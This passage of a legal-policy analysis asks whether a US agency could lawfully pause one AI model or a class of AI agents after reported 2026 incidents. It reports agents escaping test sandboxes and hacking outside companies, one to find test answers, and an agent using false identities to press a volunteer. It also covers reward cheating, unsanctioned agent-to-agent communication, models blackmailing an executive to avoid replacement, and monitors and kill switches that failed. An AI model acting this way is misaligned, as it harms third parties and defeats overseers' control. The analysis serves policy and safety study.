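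The compelling evidence standard applies to the existence of a risk, not to the harm itself, so it is less demanding than it sounds. Officials might have excellent evidence that a model has a one in fifty chance of escaping control. Whether they could act would then depend on whether that chance counts as a "serious" risk. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure would probably limit them more. Justice Rares struck down the Australian cattle ban on similar grounds, and a California judge could ask why officials had not blocked just one dangerous feature.

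The report is not binding, and the legislature would have to pass a law. If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act as introduced, California could no longer impose new duties on developers about risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Emergency shutdowns are not on that list, so the state might be able to keep that power but lose the reports and audits officials would need to decide when to use it.

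### One model or a whole class

| Power | Who acts | Evidence needed | What it reaches | How long | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 79 | National authority | A risk, plus a breach of the Act | One company's system | Until the company complies | Hearing, then national courts |
| AI Act, Article 82 | National authority | A risk, with no breach | One company's high-risk system | Until the risk has gone | Hearing and Commission review, then courts |
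| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Necessary and appropriate | One developer's model | No set limit | Hearing, then EU courts |
| EU privacy law, as used on ChatGPT | Privacy authority | A breach of privacy rules | One company's use of data | Temporary or permanent | National courts |
| California driving rules, as used on Cruise | Department of Motor Vehicles | Unsafe cars, or misrepresented safety information | One permit holder | No set limit | Hearing on request |
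| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Homeland Security | An incident has occurred | One company | No set limit | Reconsideration, then D.C. Circuit |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Commerce | A present or impending catastrophic risk | One developer's models and those derived from them | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Hearing, then district court in Washington |
| California report (proposed) | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent threat | A model | Until the danger passes | Court challenge after the order |

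Each of these powers applies to one company or one model at a time. An official who wanted to stop every model of a certain kind would have to make a separate finding for each developer, and the Kill Switch Act would also require an incident at each one. The wind cases show the danger of issuing nearly identical orders to do this.

The proposals that would cover every developer are legislative. On November 30, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The delay would not depend on any incident and would apply even to a developer with a perfect safety record. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently.

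If Congress itself wrote such a rule into a statute, nobody could challenge it as arbitrary and capricious, because the Administrative Procedure Act governs agencies, not Congress. A developer would have to argue that the statute was unconstitutional, which is much harder. Germany's Constitutional Court made a similar distinction between parliament and supervisors after Fukushima.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump can veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for rules on frontier models and predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of those rules uncertain.

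## Whether a pause on a class of AI systems would survive review

Two stops of AI systems drew wide attention in 2026, and neither used a law written for AI, according to the abstract of a paper by the law professor Oren Perez (Legal Theory Blog, *Perez on the Law of Stop*, 2026). In June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic and gave it ninety minutes to comply. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI models that work through tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face stopped them with its own defences.

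Suppose Congress had already passed a law letting an agency suspend any AI system, or class of systems, that poses an "imminent hazard", and courts read that phrase as they do in pesticide law. The agency would have to show a substantial likelihood of serious harm and weigh it against the benefits of continued use. Judges would apply ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents were responsible. On July 22 the agency halts every internet-connected agent whose model scores above a set threshold on tests of hacking ability, for 90 days, until October 19. Several developers with no known incidents sue.

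### The agency's file on July 22

The most useful document in the file would be the statement OpenAI (2026) published the day before. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released were taking a test of hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, when they got out of a "highly isolated" environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

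OpenAI also predicted that AI agents would compromise other companies more often as models with hacking skills spread. Interior had no such warning from BP in 2010 about blowouts on other rigs. OpenAI's statement included a chart by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) comparing several models on simulated attacks, which the agency pausing AI systems could have used to decide which models to cover.

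But OpenAI had also explained that the safeguards it uses for released products were off during the test. The developers would argue that their customers' agents run with those safeguards on, and so differ in the most important way from the agents that failed.

The order also has a drafting problem. It covers internet-connected agents, but OpenAI's test environment was not supposed to be connected and could only fetch software packages through an intermediary. Read literally, the order would stop a travel company's booking agent but exempt the system that broke into Hugging Face. The wind developers won partly because the order against them had a similar mismatch with the danger. The agency could fix the wording by covering any agent that runs on a machine with any network connection.

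### Four ways to draw the class

The agency defined the class by a capability threshold, but it could have defined it in other ways, and with each definition it would be alleging a different fault shared by the systems in the class.

| Class | Shared fault alleged | Evidence needed | Likeliest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Every copy has the same weights, so every copy can behave the same way | Records of the behaviour, and tests showing that it continues with normal safeguards on | The developer has already withdrawn or fixed the model |
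| All products built on the same weights | The tendency is in the model, so each product has it | Tests of a sample of products as customers use them | Each product's instructions, permissions and filters change what the model does |
| All models above a capability or compute line | Similar training gives capable models similar habits, and enough skill to do harm | The same tests on several developers' models | The line is arbitrary, and models above it behave differently |
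| One type of deployment, such as hacking tests with safeguards off | The conditions are dangerous whichever model is running | Incidents under those conditions at several developers | The pause stops the tests that reveal danger |

A pause on one model would be the easiest to justify but might achieve the least. The unreleased model did most of the damage, and OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it by July 28. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, so pausing it would affect many customers on weaker evidence.

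Whether a pause on every product built on GPT-5.6 Sol would survive review depends on how much the product around a model changes its behaviour. OpenAI later measured how often models tried to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). For example, a 100-fold drop from 10% of runs to 0.1% would still leave 1,000 attempts in a million runs. Most customers never set their agents a hacking challenge, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. But other companies' products may have weaker protections than ChatGPT, so the agency could reasonably ask their makers for test results before letting them continue.

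To pause a class of AI systems from several developers, the agency would have to define the class by either compute or capability. Compute, the amount of calculation used in training, is easier to check. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. But compute is a crude guide to hacking skill, because a small model trained mainly on code may hack better than a larger general one. Test scores match the danger more closely, but someone has to test every model near the threshold.

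Since the breach, OpenAI has required monitoring of the reasoning that models write as they work, in all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The agency could cite this threshold in a later order as a developer's own view of where the danger begins. But the developers would ask why the agency needed a shutdown when OpenAI had responded to the danger with monitoring.

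The last class in the table fits the July breach best because it covers the conditions in which the breach happened. Pausing it would affect every developer but stop only a small part of each one's business. Developers and governments use these tests to find out what a model can do before its public release, so a total halt would deprive them of that information. The agency could address this by allowing tests on machines with no network connection.

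### Did the 2026 incidents share a cause?

By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each confirmed that a model had broken into outside systems during a test. Most of the cases involved the same contractor, which weakens them as evidence of a shared fault.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, a start-up that tests AI systems. Irregular had left internet access open while the developers' safeguards were off. In one scenario, it had invented a target company whose name matched a real website. Meta blamed the same kind of "misconfiguration", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's three cases date from May, and an Irregular spokesperson said it was the same problem that had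 affected the other companies, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The breach of Hugging Face was a separate event.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had broken into real organisations, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and that everything around them was simulated, so it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

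If the contractor's mistake fully explains the incident, the case resembles that of the ski lifts whose grips came from one bad batch of steel. The right class to suspend would be Irregular's tests, and Irregular has already addressed the problem by cutting off internet access for the models it evaluates. A halt on every capable agent would be far too broad.

The mistake let the models reach the internet, but it doesn't fully explain what they did there. Three Claude models faced signs that their targets were real, and each responded differently. Opus 4.7, the oldest, concluded that it was probably attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Software it published ran on 15 real systems. The newest model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Google says Gemini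 also stopped itself in each case.

These differences make it less plausible that all capable models share a fault. If the newest models stop when they recognise a real target, a pause on models above a capability threshold could even cover the wrong ones, although Anthropic itself warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach is better evidence for a common training problem. The company identified four patterns behind the breach: cheating to earn a higher score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents adopting one another's goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the unreleased model and found that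 complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more frequent as training went on.

Other developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for completing tasks, and OpenAI notes that cheating for reward occurs in current frontier models generally. It is therefore plausible that other companies' models have a similar problem. But OpenAI examined only its own models, and it traced the unauthorised communication to training its agents to work in teams. Other companies may do that training differently or not at all.

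The number of reports is therefore a poor guide. Suppose that, before any reports, the agency's engineers saw a 20% chance that all capable agents share a dangerous tendency, and that each independent report is three times as likely if the tendency exists. Four independent reports would raise the figure to about 95%. If all the contractor's cases count as one report and the Hugging Face breach as another, it rises to about 69%. If the contractor's mistake would have produced those cases whether or not the tendency exists, they add nothing, and the breach alone gives about 43%.

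After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two reports in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern", though they show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. That is a fair judgment of the evidence at the end of July.

The lack of reports from other developers is weak evidence that their systems are safe. Anthropic started its search only because OpenAI had reported a breach. Google confirmed its cases in September, after a newspaper had reported them, although Irregular had told the affected companies in late July. If an agency had issued an order on July 22 requiring every developer above the line to search its test records, it could have learned about the cases at Meta and Google within weeks.

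### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI supplied evidence that doesn't depend on Irregular. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

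| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The agency would use these figures to show that the behaviour is not limited to OpenAI or to one contractor. Models from two developers behaved this way under a government's supervision, on a network that AISI had opened on purpose, and AISI had not told the agents to deceive anybody.

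The developers would use the same figures to challenge the class. If the 122 runs were independent, chance would put Mythos 5 that far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol less than 2% of the time, so the two models seem to differ, although both are highly capable. Zero in 44 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6.6%, but it gives the agency no reason to think that any of those five models has the fault.

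But the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The 21% may therefore mostly reflect that agent's persistence, and the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less reliable than it looks.

AISI's test conditions also differed greatly from ordinary use. It had switched off the filters that block misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, though some agents misbehaved even with a correct prompt. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. A judge could accept the runs as proof that two developers' models can behave this way, but the runs don't show how often a customer's agent would.

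The incident took place between July 25 and July 28, during the first week of the hypothetical pause. If the order had made Anthropic and OpenAI withdraw their models from outside testers, AISI would have had no incident to report, and the agency would have lacked some of its best evidence for an extension.

### Research on failures that carry over between models

Researchers had compared developers' models before July 2026, so the agency could have put their work in its file on the first day.

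*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and an attack that worked on one model often worked on others. The researchers found little connection between a model's size or capability and its resistance to these attacks. These findings support pausing a class of systems from several developers, but they don't support defining that class by capability unless the agency explains that a more capable agent can do more harm once tricked.

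The Hugging Face breach involved no attacker, so studies of unprompted misbehaviour are more relevant. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers led by Aengus Lynch tested 16 models from several developers in a simulated company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that it could blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. OpenAI's o3 did so in 9% of runs of an adapted version. The researchers had built the scenario to leave few other options, and all of these models are now more than a year old. Still, the study suggests that the same fault can appear in different developers' models at very different rates, which makes it harder to defend an order that treats every model above a threshold alike.

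*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, also supports defining the class by shared weights. It found that a model trained on another model's outputs could pick up its traits, even from lists of numbers that seemed unrelated to them. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models. A regulator who suspends one model therefore has some reason to include others built on the same base, and less reason to include a rival's model with similar abilities.

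### The agency's argument, and the developers' replies

The agency would first argue that on July 22 nobody outside OpenAI could say why the agents had behaved as they did, so nobody could rule out the same behaviour in other agents. The developers would cite Judge Feldman's drilling ruling, and the agency would cite the aviation rule, which doesn't require a known cause. That rule helps only if the agency can also explain why the same behaviour is likely in other companies' models.

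The argument that a pause is justified because the cause is unknown weakened on August 26, when OpenAI published its own explanation, but it did not disappear. OpenAI had asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of July 7 to 13 (Fortune, 2026), although the first signs of the behaviour go back to May. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a full inquiry would need access to the models and complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data. An agency with the power to demand these things could not keep citing the unknown cause if it never asked for them.

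Next the agency would say that developers use shared methods, which is true of reinforcement learning and long tasks with tools. The developers would answer that every airline in 1979 maintained its DC-10s, but only those that used a forklift cracked them. Whether other models share the fault depends on the details of training, such as whether a developer rewards cheating by accident or teaches its agents to stop when a task is impossible. Those details are usually secret, so the agency could argue that nobody can yet check the other models, as the government successfully argued about foreign lorry drivers. The developers could defeat that argument by handing over the details, and a judge might expect the agency to give them a week to do it.

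The agency would find severity harder to show than the headlines suggest. Hugging Face lost limited private data, and the worst of Anthropic's cases exposed several hundred rows of a company's database. The developers would also quote Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the breach. According to Fortune (2026), he said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agency would answer that the statute concerns future harm, and that AI agents able to take over servers at one company could do so at a hospital. Under the reasoning in *Ethyl*, a small chance of a very large harm can be enough. But the agency has to estimate that chance, at least roughly, and an order issued the day after the disclosure would probably not contain an estimate.

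The July breach also had not come from a product in customers' hands. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), gave a reason to worry about such products too. He wrote that personal agents with access to people's email and shared documents provide the same ingredients as the July tests, and that a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next, could use them. This is a plausible prediction by an expert, and a court would give an agency some latitude to adopt it. Green made it after the first two months of the hypothetical pause, so it could support only a later order.

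The developers' best objection would be that the agency could have taken narrower measures, such as banning hacking tests with safeguards off or requiring live monitoring. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but that the system was not running on those tests. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it first found signs of a problem. Under *State Farm*, the agency would have to explain why measures like these were not enough.

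The agency would have real evidence for its answer by September, though none of it was in the file on July 22. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI's claim about its monitoring also relies partly on hindsight, because it tuned the system to behaviour it already knew had occurred. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that an automated kill switch failed on September 20 and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

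Finally, the agency would point out that the pause is limited to 90 days. A fixed end helps, but the developers would ask what the agency planned to do with the time. An order with a timetable (records from developers by day 10, comparative tests by day 30, a decision on exceptions by day 45) would be much easier to defend than one with only an end date. If the agency had no such plan, a judge could reasonably ask why it had not chosen 30 days.

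### What a pause would cost

Hugging Face's security team used AI agents to detect and stop the intrusion, and had begun investigating it with open-source models by the time OpenAI got in touch. A halt on capable agents could have disabled those tools at the company under attack, depending on which systems it covered. An agency therefore has reason to check who uses the agents for defence before it sets the scope of a halt. EPA lost the dinoseb case because it neglected a similar question about growers.

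An exemption for defenders would reduce this harm, but the agency would need to know whom to trust, because the skills used to find and repair a weakness can also be used to exploit it. OpenAI already runs a vetting programme for security users and added Hugging Face to it after the breach. The agency could accept such programmes provisionally and check the users afterwards.

The pause would not bind attackers or foreign developers. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The agency could respond that this is a reason to spend 90 days repairing defences, but the pause would take some of the best tools away from the people doing the repairs.

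Rivalry with China would certainly come up, since President Trump said in September that he worried more about losing America's lead than about the risks of AI. The order's effect on that lead would depend on whether it covered research. Developers train models by having agents use tools, sometimes with a network connection, so the agency would have to say whether it meant to stop training as well as customers' use. If the order exempted training, the lead would shrink less, but the order would not cover the setting in which OpenAI first saw the behaviour.

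Under a statute that weighs costs, the scope of a pause affects how much evidence the agency needs, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the agents above the line are worth $50 million a day to their users and makers, so a 90-day halt costs $4.5 billion. If the agency fears an attack costing $100 billion, the halt is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that attack during those 90 days by at least 4.5 percentage points. If the agency instead stops only hacking tests with safeguards off, at $2 million a day, the halt costs $180 million and needs to lower the chance by only 0.18 points. The agency could defend the 0.18-point estimate with one breach and an engineer's judgment, but it would need much more evidence for the 4.5-point estimate.

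### What would sustain each pause on day 1, day 30 and day 90

A judge would review the July 22 order based on the agency's file as of that date, even if the ruling came in late August. The government could still cite later incidents to argue that an injunction would harm the public, and that argument would be stronger if the agency had exempted defenders.

Not all the evidence that arrived during the 90 days favoured the agency. By day 30, August 20, the agency would have had Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures and AISI's runs, but not OpenAI's explanation, which came six days later. In a letter about Meta's case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company authorised weaker safeguards during tests, which again points to a fault in testing.

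By day 90, October 19, the agency could add Google's cases, the failed kill switch and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. The number of incidents would prove little until somebody had separated the serious ones from the trivial ones. The heads of several leading developers had also endorsed slower improvement of models, but a court should not take that as consent to switching off their customers' agents.

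The table treats each date as a fresh decision on the evidence then available.

| Scope of pause | Day 1 (July 22) | Day 30 (August 20) | Day 90 (October 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | OpenAI's admission that the model broke out and into another company is probably enough | The research model is already shut down; a pause on GPT-5.6 Sol would need tests with normal safeguards on | Only independent tests in which the behaviour survives OpenAI's fixes |
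| All products built on the same weights | GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the breach might support a halt of some days while makers send in their safety data | Poor results from a sample of products, or a maker's refusal to supply any | Outside tests contradicting OpenAI's finding that normal product settings cut the risk more than 100-fold |
| All internet-connected agents above a capability line | Probably not enough for 90 days; published test scores, the transfer research and an exemption for defenders might support two or three weeks | Anthropic's and AISI's cases, if the agency explains why the contractor's mistake does not account for the pattern; still doubtful without data on ordinary use | The same tests on several developers' released agents, showing the behaviour with safeguards on, plus proof that monitoring and shutdown controls fail |
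| Hacking tests with safeguards off, at every developer | OpenAI's admission that its isolation failed is probably enough | Incidents at three developers and AISI are enough | Enough for any developer that cannot show secure isolation and live monitoring |
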